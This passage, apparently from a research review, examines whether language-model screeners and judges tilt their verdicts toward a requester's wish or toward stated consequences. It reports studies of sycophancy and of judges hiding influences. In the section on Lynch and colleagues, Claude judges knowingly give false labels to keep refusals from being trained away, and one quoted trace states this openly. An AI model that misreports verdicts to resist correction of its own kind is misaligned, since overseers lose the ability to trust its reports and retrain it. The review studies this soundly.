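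The test then combines each rule with three goals. In one prompt the organisation wants to find what to cut, in another it wants to find what to keep, and a neutral prompt leaves out both goals. The final question must stay the same, so that "Yes" always means that the licence meets the rule. If the question changed with the goal, a model that tends to answer "No" whatever the question, as some did in the work by Dong and colleagues, would appear to respond to the goal.

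Adding any sentence can change verdicts, so a second neutral prompt should include an irrelevant sentence of matched length, such as "We exported these records from the finance system on Monday." That makes eight combinations of rule and prompt. The experimenter should write each in several wordings and run every item several times. Mazaheri and Mazaheri used five wordings and eight runs per item, with some randomness in the model's answers. Without randomness, the model would always give its more likely verdict, so a goal that raised the chance of a flag from 30% to 40% would not change the recorded result. Some of their findings about which part of the earlier conversation shifted the threshold held only under certain wordings.

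Two checks would make a null result informative. The first is to state openly in the prompt that one kind of error is worse than the other, to confirm that the model's threshold can move at all. Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran a similar check and excluded two models whose false-alarm rates didn't change under explicit framing. The second, from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), is to show a model its own prompt in a fresh session and ask what the request was probably for. If the model names the same purpose for the neutral prompt and the cutting prompt, the framing may have been too faint, or the model may have guessed the goal from the neutral version.

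The main outcomes are d′ and c for each combination.

| Result | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|
| The goal changes the number of flags only under the vague rule | The model used the goal to interpret the rule |
| Under both rules, the cutting goal lowers c and the keeping goal raises it | The verdicts tilt toward the wish |
| Both goals and the sham sentence shift c in the same direction | Extra text changes the verdicts |
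| The goal raises d′ and leaves c alone | The goal drew attention to relevant evidence |

The first row is the least certain, because a tilt might appear only where the rule leaves room for it. The experiment would need 320,000 verdicts per model, from eight combinations, five wordings and eight runs of 1,000 items. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for current models. At those prices the experiment would be affordable, at roughly $100 to $2,300 per model.

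### Counting the changed verdicts

Because every licence goes through every prompt, the experimenter can compare each one with itself. Suppose that in one run the cutting goal leads the model to flag 60 licences it had left alone under the neutral prompt, and to drop 20 it had flagged. The other 920 verdicts stay the same. McNemar's test uses only the 80 that changed. If the goal had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the two groups should be about the same size. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

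(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 20 or more in fewer than one in 100,000 trials. Even with several runs per licence, the experimenter should enter each licence only once, because repeated verdicts on the same licence aren't independent.

McNemar's test doesn't show whether the new flags were correct. Suppose the neutral prompt produced a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If the net gain of 40 flags consists of 15 true members and 25 non-members, d′ barely changes (from 2.56 to 2.51) and c falls from 0 to −0.22, which is a looser threshold. If all 40 are non-members, c falls similarly, to −0.18, but d′ drops to 2.20, so the goal has also made the model worse at telling used licences from unused ones. McNemar's statistic can be 20 in both cases.

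It also doesn't measure changes that cancel out. A cue that adds 40 flags and removes 40 others gives a statistic of zero, even though 80 verdicts changed. To count these changes, Lukassen and colleagues send the original prompt twice and the altered prompt once. They then subtract the share of verdicts that change between the two original runs from the share that change with the cue. The difference is the "excess". If 40 of the 1,000 licences change between two neutral runs and 80 change when the goal appears, the excess is 4 per 100.

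The excess can understate the cue's effect, because chance sometimes reverses a change the cue has made. Suppose the cue alone would change 20 verdicts in 100 and chance alone would change 10. If the two act independently, about 26 verdicts will differ, and subtracting the 10 due to chance leaves an excess of 16 instead of 20. Lukassen and colleagues show that the excess never overstates the effect as long as chance changes verdicts equally often with and without the cue.

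They applied the measure to LLM judges, language models that grade other text, which here had to choose the better of two answers. These are the results for five models from 2026, as changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance:

| Cue | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer rewritten in an emotional tone | 38 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
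| Invented citation on the better answer | 29 | 31 | 35 | 29 | 26 |
| Padding on the better answer | 19 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Answers in swapped order | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The neutral note works as a sham sentence, and it had almost no effect. The claim that most people prefer the worse answer, the closest cue to a requester's wish, changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 after subtracting the changes seen when the same prompt is rerun. The subtraction matters for effects this small because Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 12% of its verdicts when the prompt included this claim, but also 9% when the prompt was rerun unchanged. These results are mildly reassuring about current models, but the prompt told the judges to be as objective as possible, which a hopeful manager's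 prompt may not do, and the claim described a popular opinion rather than a request.

Cheaper systems did worse. The study mainly tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, so they are an obvious choice for screening long lists. The claimed majority changed between 3 and 27 of their verdicts per 100. The two highest rates, 26 and 27, came from systems built on Qwen3.8-27B, which changed only 6 of its own verdicts per 100.

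In most tests, the cues mainly changed close calls. Typed decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A fair response to new costs would also change the close calls first if the old cut-off was near 0.5. So if a goal mostly affected borderline licences, that would not show whether the model had responded to the costs or to the requester's wish.

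## Does research on sycophancy predict a tilt?

Research on sycophancy makes a tilt plausible, especially where the inclusion rule is vague, but we can't use it to estimate how many extra items a model would flag. Most of it is about chatbots that agree with something the user has said. The manager with the budget screen has said nothing about any particular licence, and only the wording of the request shows that they hope for cuts. To predict a tilt from this research, we have to assume that a model that defers to an opinion about one item will also defer to a general wish when it screens a thousand.

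### From a stated opinion to a wish

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They first gave each assistant the text alone, then added a statement from the user, such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument", or one saying whether the user had written the text. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. The assistants were more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

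This experiment is relevant to screening because liking a text is closer to a wish than to a factual belief. But an assistant can soften its tone without changing its verdict, and screening records only the verdict. For example, an assistant might comment more warmly on a wrong maths solution and still mark it wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in the human ratings that developers use to train assistants. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, and the researchers used the labels to predict which response people had preferred. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points. The ratings therefore somewhat favoured responses that told people what they wanted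 to hear, but they came from conversations with an assistant, not from people comparing long and short cut lists.

Newer models still follow users' opinions, even within a single message. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 openly available models, adding a right or wrong opinion from the user to the same message. Every model was most accurate when the opinion was right and least accurate when it was wrong. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often. It made little difference whether the user said that the answer was for "a very important project" or that they were just curious.

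The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" With a wrong answer in place of X, it cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. But this question asks what "we" think, which the user has just stated, so the result may not carry over to a manager who asks what "we can cut". An unnamed expert's wrong opinion had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points.

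*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) comes closer to a screening judgment. The model gets a single message, which may state a preference but doesn't argue for it, and must answer yes or no. The study covered 106 models and 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a habit of saying "yes" would cancel out. Stating a choice first ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by 24 points on average, and it did so in 105 of the 106 models.

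Those 24 points probably overstate how much a requester's wish would tilt a factual screening judgment. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if a user asking for everyday advice adds a preference but no new information, a model that changes sides must be sycophantic. That seems too strong for cat names, because a good name is partly one that the owner likes. The argument works much better for licences, because a manager's hope doesn't affect whether a licence is unused.

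Some hopeful wordings also lowered agreement, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?", which makes the user's preference just as plain. It reduced agreement by 7 points on average, and newer models tended to resist it more. Compared with the plain question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with this wording, but 14 points more often when "maybe?" replaced "right?". A model that noticed and resisted a wish for approval should have resisted both wordings. Parikh concludes that the resistant models were responding to the form of the request.

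The result also depended on which neutral question was used for comparison. On average, the models said "yes" to 48% of questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" and to 71% of questions like "Should I go with Luna?" Compared with the second kind, "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points instead of 7. A screening test with only one hopeful sentence and one neutral prompt could therefore find a tilt, no tilt or a reverse tilt in the same model.

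All these users stated their views or preferences. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied views that models had to infer. They collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 US college students, then had two models explain political topics with and without that history. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved toward a student's politics, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those politics from the history. The requester's wish is usually much easier to infer from a screening prompt, because a request like "find what we can cut" is short and mostly about cutting.

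Jain and colleagues also found that Llama 4 Scout gave 15% more agreeable personal advice after a synthetic conversation that didn't come from the user. A sham sentence can reveal this kind of effect.

### What the word covers

Whether tilting a screening judgment counts as sycophancy depends on the definition. Ye and colleagues classify sycophantic behaviour by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through subtler means such as framing and omission. These are the numbers of the 70 papers they reviewed that covered each kind. Some papers covered several.

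| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: traits | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

A model that flags a licence in regular use because the manager hopes for cuts is deferring to a wish, since the manager made no claim for it to agree with. Each "Yes" looks like an ordinary verdict, so the deference shows only when someone compares the number of "Yes" answers with the number under a neutral prompt. If the inclusion rule is precise, this behaviour fits best among the implicit responses to checkable claims, which 11 papers covered. If the rule is vague, "can cut" is partly a matter of opinion, so the tilt would fit better in the next column, which has 16 papers. Far more papers study models that openly abandon a right answer for the user's wrong one.

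Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Implicit deference to a user's position averaged 1.20 and explicit deference 1.13, so on average the researchers considered the two about equally sycophantic. Individual ratings varied widely, though. The list included only one implicit response to a checkable claim, the harmless one of reflecting the user's stance when it "aligns with sound reasoning". The survey therefore doesn't show whether experts would call a skewed count sycophantic.

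General sycophancy scores are a poor guide to choosing a model for screening because sycophancy covers a variety of behaviours. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in a benchmark that challenged factual answers, but the least sycophantic in one that measured validation and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice.

### When there is no conversation

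Many sycophancy experiments measure what a model does when the user contradicts it, which seldom happens in screening. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much the conversational format matters. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then took a conflicting answer to each question from another model. They either presented the conflicting answer and its reasoning as the user's reply, or showed the model both answers in one message and asked it to choose the more accurate one.

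On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56% of the time when it came as a reply and 44% of the time when they saw both answers together. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, at 86% against 57%. Only GPT-4o-mini adopted the conflicting answer more often when it saw both together (46% against 38%). Some of these changes were improvements, because about half of the original answers were wrong. When the models had first answered correctly, they abandoned their answer an average of 45% of the time after a reply and 31% of the time when they saw both together.

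Screening is more like the direct comparison, because the model usually judges each item in a fresh prompt and has no earlier answer to withdraw. The conversation's extra effect, about 12 points here, should therefore mostly disappear. The 31% in the direct comparison isn't evidence of a tilt either, because nobody had expressed a wish for either answer. Those were ordinary mistakes in weighing two arguments. Giving in to an objection may also be a separate behaviour from following a claim in the prompt, since *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins in training.

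Models can still defer when the user sends only one message. In tests by Parikh and by Seo and colleagues, the models followed the user without any back-and-forth. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models agreed with users more often when users stated their view in the original prompt than when they objected later. Similarly, a requester who expresses hope for an outcome in a screening prompt does so before the model has judged anything.

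A manager may also respond to the result of a screen with "Only 60? There must be more." Kim and Khashabi found that short, assertive replies were especially effective at changing models' answers. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", the models switched to C 85% of the time and gave up 76% of their correct answers. When they were asked more formally to assess the bare answer C, they switched 24% of the time. The short reply sounds partly like an order, so some of this may be obedience. Either way, a manager who complains about a short list will probably get a longer one, even if the model missed nothing.

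### Which judgments give way

How often models yield depends heavily on the kind of question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 items, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each model first answered without knowing the user's view. The user then pushed a wrong answer, or a stance on an open question, in three further messages. Two other models labelled the replies. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model ended up endorsing the user's position, excluding those in which its first answer already did.

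| Type of question | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting the answer takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hard the user's claim is to check and whether training discourages the model from agreeing. Models learn not to invent figures or take sides on contested policies, but they learn no such rule about personal choices. On the harder puzzles, the models yielded in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't. So they yielded mostly on puzzles they couldn't reliably solve.

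If screens follow the same pattern, the risk of a tilt should depend largely on the inclusion rule. A model can check "no login for six months" against a complete login record almost as easily as it can check an established fact. Good evidence can also outweigh the user's view. When Shapira and colleagues had the user and a more credible source support different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. "Could the organisation do without this?" is more like a personal choice, because no record can answer it. The VA's ceiling-lift contract posed a different difficulty, because what it paid for was a matter of fact but the model had extracted no facts to check against.

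Reasoning may help on questions with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues reran two of the models at maximum reasoning effort, and neither accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle or a system of equations in any conversation. The effect on personal choices differed between the models. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 25% of them, down from 44%, while GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed about 90% with or without reasoning.

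The style of pressure hardly mattered. Plain repetition succeeded in 15% of conversations, and adding an emotional appeal or a bad argument lowered the figure to about 13%. Parikh, and also Kim and Khashabi, found that small changes in wording had large effects. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues only added text before the sentence naming the user's answer, while the other researchers changed the sentence itself. In screening, the wording of the question may therefore matter more than a paragraph above it about the budget crisis. But Yang and colleagues always paired the added text with an explicit push, so we can't tell from their study what such a paragraph would do alone.

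Even low rates of yielding would matter on a long list. In the budget screen from the first section, the model flagged 140 lines and correctly rejected 855. If a requester's wish for cuts turned those rejections into flags as often as the model yielded to users in this experiment, the 1.3% rate for established facts would lengthen the list to about 151 lines. The 6.4% rate for easy puzzles would lengthen it to about 195, and the 29.7% rate for hard ones to about 395, with only 12% of them correctly flagged. A wish alone would probably have less effect, because the users in the experiment named a particular answer and pushed for it three times.

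### The same facts with a goal added

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, studied the effect of a stated goal without any pushback. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts for that person. The neutral instructions were to write a concise summary to support the decision. The other instructions gave the model a role in an institution and stated the institution's goal for the summary, such as encouraging people to take part. Both versions used the same facts in the same order.

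The goal barely affected which facts the models included, but it had a larger effect on their order. The models included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, down from 99.6%, and 98.9% of the favourable ones, down from 99.3%. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable fact came first in about 11 more pairs out of every 100.

The models also worded facts more favourably to the goal. Another model scored the presentation of each fact as favouring the goal (+1), neutral (0) or working against it (−1), and the average score rose by 0.20. Describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" would count as favouring the goal. Scores rose in all 12 configurations, from 0.15 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.30 for DeepSeek v4 with reasoning. Across the five measures combined, reasoning increased the distortion in some models and reduced it in others. This differs from the puzzle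 results, perhaps because there is no correct answer to how favourably a cost should be described.

These results are only partly evidence of sycophancy, because the instructions included the summary's goal, so a model that wrote more favourably was doing some of what the institution had asked. By contrast, a requester who writes "We have to find savings this quarter" gives a reason for the screen but doesn't ask the model to present any licence unfavourably.

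Deciding whether to include a fact is the part of this experiment most like a screening verdict, and the models' decisions hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against a tilt, because a summary has room for six short facts and the models had little reason to leave any out. A shift in threshold would mainly affect borderline items, and this task had almost none.

The changes in wording could still affect verdicts when a screen describes the evidence before judging it. If a model describes a licence with one login a month as "barely used", a "yes" becomes easier to justify. The VA tool could have introduced a slant this way, because its instruction about what to cut appeared even in the pass that only extracted facts. Comparing the facts extracted with and without the instruction would test for this slant separately from any change in the verdicts.

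## Do judges change their verdicts when told the consequences?

Justin Fox never told ChatGPT that a "Yes" could end a grant. If he had, the model might have flagged more grants or fewer. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on LLM judges that label chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Telling the judges the consequences mostly made them flag fewer responses, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than the researchers conclude.

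They assembled 1,520 responses and kept them fixed throughout. The responses belong to three benchmarks: HarmBench (harmful requests), WildGuard (adversarial prompts from real use) and MT-Bench (ordinary questions). Each benchmark has equal numbers of good answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and borderline answers. A borderline answer about household chemicals, for example, explains which mixtures release toxic vapour but leaves out the safety warnings.

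The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ("R1" below), the only one that writes out its reasoning first. Each judged every response under four system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a request, for a total of 18,240 verdicts. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three each added a consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues describe the added text as a single sentence, but the full prompts add two sentences under the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT".

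They measure the effect as a verdict shift:

ΔV = (100 / N) × Σ (v with the consequence − v at baseline)

N is the number of responses, and v is 1 for an unsafe verdict and 0 for a safe one. If a judge changes 20 of 150 verdicts from unsafe to safe and 5 from safe to unsafe, the sum is −15 and ΔV is −10 percentage points. Like McNemar's test, ΔV does not detect changes that cancel out.

The borderline answers usually shifted most. These are the percentages that each judge flagged as unsafe:

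| Judge and benchmark | Baseline | Retraining | Withdrawal | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| R1, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| R1, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

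Gupta and colleagues emphasise R1's drop from 33.1% to 23.3%, or about 15 fewer flags among 150 responses. Their abstract mentions it alongside the threats of retraining and withdrawal, but it came from the promise of release. The threat of withdrawal lowered the same figure by only 2.3 points.

All three judges flagged fewer borderline HarmBench answers whichever consequence they were told. Gupta and colleagues speculate that training on human approval taught the models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes sound high. They had expected the promise of release to make the judges stricter, which would also have been the fair response, because missing an unsafe response does more harm if millions of people will use the model. A threat of withdrawal makes a false alarm more harmful, so some leniency there could be reasonable. On WildGuard, the promise of release did make R1 slightly stricter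 on all four kinds of response, and Qwen flagged more responses of two kinds and no fewer of the others.

### How firm is the pattern?

Gupta and colleagues base their general claim on 72 combinations of judge, consequence, kind of response and benchmark, excluding MT-Bench. They report that ΔV, the change in the share of responses flagged, was zero or negative in 58 of them, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if each direction were equally likely. Their detailed results show 46 decreases, ten zeros and 16 increases, which makes 56 rather than 58. Nearly all the imbalance comes from HarmBench, where the share fell in 30 combinations and rose in 3. On WildGuard it fell in 16 and rose in 13, and DeepSeek-V3 accounted for ten of those 16 decreases.

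The probability calculation also assumes that the combinations are independent, but all three consequences use the same responses and the same baseline run. If a judge flagged unusually many responses in that run, it would look more lenient in all three comparisons. Refusals add little information because the judges flagged at most 2.1% of them at baseline. Qwen flagged none under any prompt, which accounts for six of the ten zeros, and ten of the 46 falls amount to only one or two refusals each.

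The average effect is small. The detailed results for the two benchmarks give a mean ΔV between −0.3 and −2.6 points for each judge and consequence, not the −2.2 to −3.5 that the researchers state. Chance could produce shifts of that size in a single combination. R1's settings allowed some randomness, and each judge assessed each response only once per prompt. If chance alone changed 10% of 150 verdicts, ΔV would typically move by two or three points in either direction. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found that identical reruns disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the judge, even at the least random setting.

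The evidence is stronger for the larger shifts. Gupta and colleagues tested five of the largest with McNemar's test and found them all significant, although picking the largest shifts makes significant results more likely. On HarmBench, the effect also looks like a change in threshold. If openly harmful answers count as true members and good answers as non-members, the threat of retraining raised the threshold, c, by 0.15 to 0.17 in all three judges and changed sensitivity, d′, by at most 0.13. The audit-and-repair experiment moved c in the same direction. On WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3's threshold rose by a similar amount, but the other two judges' thresholds barely changed.

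The study has no sham sentence, so the judges might have reacted to any official-sounding addition. Weng and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They added version numbers and review notes to the safety policy given to four other judges, which changed 43 of 800 verdicts. Of these, 35 went from safe to unsafe, the opposite of the main shift on HarmBench. But those judges had a written policy, and the irrelevant details may have made it seem stricter.

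Gupta and colleagues gave their judges no definition of "unsafe", which seems to have affected the MT-Bench results. On that benchmark, Qwen flagged 77% of refusals as unsafe at baseline. Refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful but hardly dangerous, so Qwen was probably using "unsafe" to mean "bad". Telling the judges any of the three consequences raised the share of refusals that each judge flagged, by up to 11 points for DeepSeek-V3. The same prompts lowered DeepSeek-V3's flags on flawed answers by 6 to 12.5 points, so the judges did not become more lenient about everything. R1 gave only 9 to 13 verdicts per combination on this benchmark, too few to use.

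### A consequence is not a wish

None of the four prompts revealed which verdict the requester wanted. A company auditing a chatbot might want to catch every unsafe response or might want the chatbot to pass, and the threat of withdrawal is compatible with either. The experiment therefore tests whether stakes affect verdicts, not whether judges favor the verdict the requester wants. Most of the clear shifts were toward fewer flags, so telling judges the consequences doesn't by itself predict over-inclusion.

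Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, provide stronger evidence that the direction in which verdicts shift depends on the consequence. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction, such as one to help maintain a mass-surveillance system. The judges had to label whether the model had complied with its operator, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, they told judges that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In another, they attached the same consequence to the label "compliant".

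Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when told that the correct label would train refusals away, and in 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6% and 16.7%, with 27.8% when the prompt included no consequence. In the reversed version, the correct label also protected the refusals, so the low error rates there don't show that the judges became more careful. Four models from other companies gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of calls under the first prompt. This isn't a fair ranking of companies, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

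The stated purpose of the labels was to discourage refusals, so the Claude judges moved away from what the requester seemed to want. A model screening items could similarly flag fewer of them if it objects to what will happen to flagged items. Someone counting the flags might mistake this for caution about the evidence.

When Lynch and colleagues made the inclusion rule precise by specifying that even an ethical refusal counts as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. Most of its other replies contained no valid label, usually because it declined to choose. So not all of the earlier errors were honest readings of a vague rule.

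*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where the outcome with better consequences is also the one the user seems to want. A user asks for the most accurate estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a certain number, the user and a friend will donate to a good cause; otherwise, they will donate to a bad one. In a second version, the good cause gets the donation if the estimate is below that number. Most models tended to give estimates on the side that helped the good cause.

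Betley and colleagues attribute this to the models' own values. A reader commenting on their Alignment Forum post about *Value Leakage* objected that the user had in effect told the model which answer they wanted. Johannes Treutlein, one of the researchers, accepted this as a reasonable hypothesis for this task but noted that the user had also asked for accuracy. In another version, the estimate only decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models were still biased, but less so, which suggests that both a user's interest and a moral outcome can matter. The reader also pointed out that an estimate like this can change a lot without becoming clearly false.

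Judges may react more to claims about an item than to information about stakes. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), stating that a particular fault was present affected judges' verdicts far more than asking them to check for it. On four of five datasets, a claim that the work had failed also turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than a matching claim of success did, so judges don't have a general bias toward leniency. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 safety judges and found that they mostly kept their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their prior view.

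### Do judges admit the influence?

Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of R1's reasoning traces for signs that the consequences influenced its verdicts. They found no match for words and phrases such as "decommission", "millions of users" and "my verdict will", and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this kind of bias.

But a count of exactly zero is suspicious, because the list also includes "production", "consequence" and "I need to be careful", which a model would probably write occasionally when judging answers about dangerous chemicals, whatever its system prompt. Gupta and colleagues don't describe testing the search on a trace known to contain a match, so the search may have failed. Most of the traces are also from verdicts that didn't change, so there may have been no influence to mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which covers hiring, loan and university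 admission decisions, uses a better criterion. It counts a bias as unmentioned only if the bias significantly changes decisions and the model rarely mentions it when the decision changed.

Even a working keyword search can miss a paraphrase, such as "this could finish the other system", or count a passing mention as an admission. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three methods on 10,276 traces in which models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. Keyword patterns alone found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of traces. Sending the remaining traces to a panel of language models raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

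Some differences within these totals are much larger. When the hint was someone's opinion, the keywords matched 96.8% of traces, but Sonnet judged that only 53.9% treated the opinion as a reason. For one small model, Nemotron-Nano-9B, the keywords found acknowledgements in 37.5% of traces and the panel raised that to 67.4%, so the keywords had missed many. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes some useful precautions: checking the keywords against runs without a hint, to catch false matches, and having three language models read every trace that the keywords miss.

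A trace can also mention the influence and deny it. In one giraffe example from Betley and colleagues, an estimate below 40 million would have helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and lowered its figure several times, ending at 36 million, while repeatedly writing that this was its honest best estimate. A keyword search for "threshold" would count this as an admission. Betley and colleagues instead had a language model classify traces by whether they admitted a bias, mentioned a possible one, denied it or didn't mention it.

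In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two responses and give a short reason. Each response had an invented label about its date or author. The researchers swapped the labels and measured the change in how often each model chose the first response. For creative writing, swapping "1950" and "2025" changed this rate by 9 to 71 percentage points. Four models never mentioned the date in their reasons, and the other two mentioned it at most 5% of the time. Swapping labels that attributed one response to a person and the other to a language model changed the rate by 7 to 45 points, and the models mentioned these labels at most 2% of the time.

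The title is slightly overstated. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, and both still favoured the newer answer. Both models also often mentioned the supposed author's ethnicity on those questions, although it barely affected their choices. The format may partly explain the omissions elsewhere, because the judges gave their choice first and then only a brief reason. These results show that a judge can leave an influence out of its stated reasons, but a date is not a goal, so they don't show that a judge would hide a requester's wish.

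Some of the Claude judges in Lynch and colleagues' experiment were far more open. In one trace, Mythos Preview wrote that the literal answer was "non-compliant", considered what that label would teach future models, and then answered "compliant". A person reading that trace would have spotted the problem immediately, but could not have done so if the screen had saved only the one-word labels.

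## How far does threshold wording move the count?

A requester can also set the threshold openly, by telling the model to be strict or to include anything doubtful. A model that then flags more items is following instructions. Experiments with such instructions still help in judging a tilt, because they show how much wording can change a model's judgments when the requester states the direction. That effect can be compared with the effect of wording changes that nobody meant as instructions.

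### Asking for strict or lenient verdicts

Before their main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested three added sentences on five open models. The models were checking correct mathematical solutions, so every error they reported was a false alarm. One sentence strongly encouraged leniency, another strongly encouraged strictness, and the third was a plain restatement.

The leniency sentence lowered the false-alarm rate by 13.9 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B, by 4.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and by 1.8 in Qwen3.6-35B, though the last change was too small to distinguish from zero. Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.6-27B each lost roughly a fifth of their false alarms. Ministral's drop was larger in percentage points because it normally raised false alarms on about 69% of correct solutions, against about 19% for Qwen3.6-27B.

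The sentence given to the models stated that such solutions "very rarely contain subtle errors" and that reviewers attract far more criticism for a harmless flag than for a missed error. Even this strong push for leniency therefore included claims about the base rate and consequences of errors, in addition to a wish.

The push for strictness had a much larger effect on Qwen3.6-35B, adding 12.3 points to its false-alarm rate. But the plain restatement added 6.8 points, so perhaps only half of the increase came from the push itself. In two Gemma models, none of the three sentences had an effect distinguishable from noise.

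Weng and colleagues got far larger shifts by rewriting the threshold in the inclusion rule. Their judges read records of AI agents at work and labelled each safe or unsafe under a written policy. The strict and lenient policies covered the same risks, but the strict one used phrases such as "any violation" where the lenient one required "clear and significant violations". The researchers also reworded the policy, and three human annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed.

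| Judge | Verdicts changed by switching from strict to lenient | Verdicts changed by equivalent rewording, beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% |

All but one of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy went from unsafe to safe. The percentages of verdicts that changed would probably be lower on ordinary records, because Weng and colleagues drew half of their sample from records on which human labellers applying a strict and a lenient standard disagreed. Those records make up only about a tenth of the benchmark. If the 200 records in this test kept the sample's balance, a judge that matched the human labels would have changed about half of its verdicts. By that standard, DeepSeek changed too many and Claude Haiku too few.

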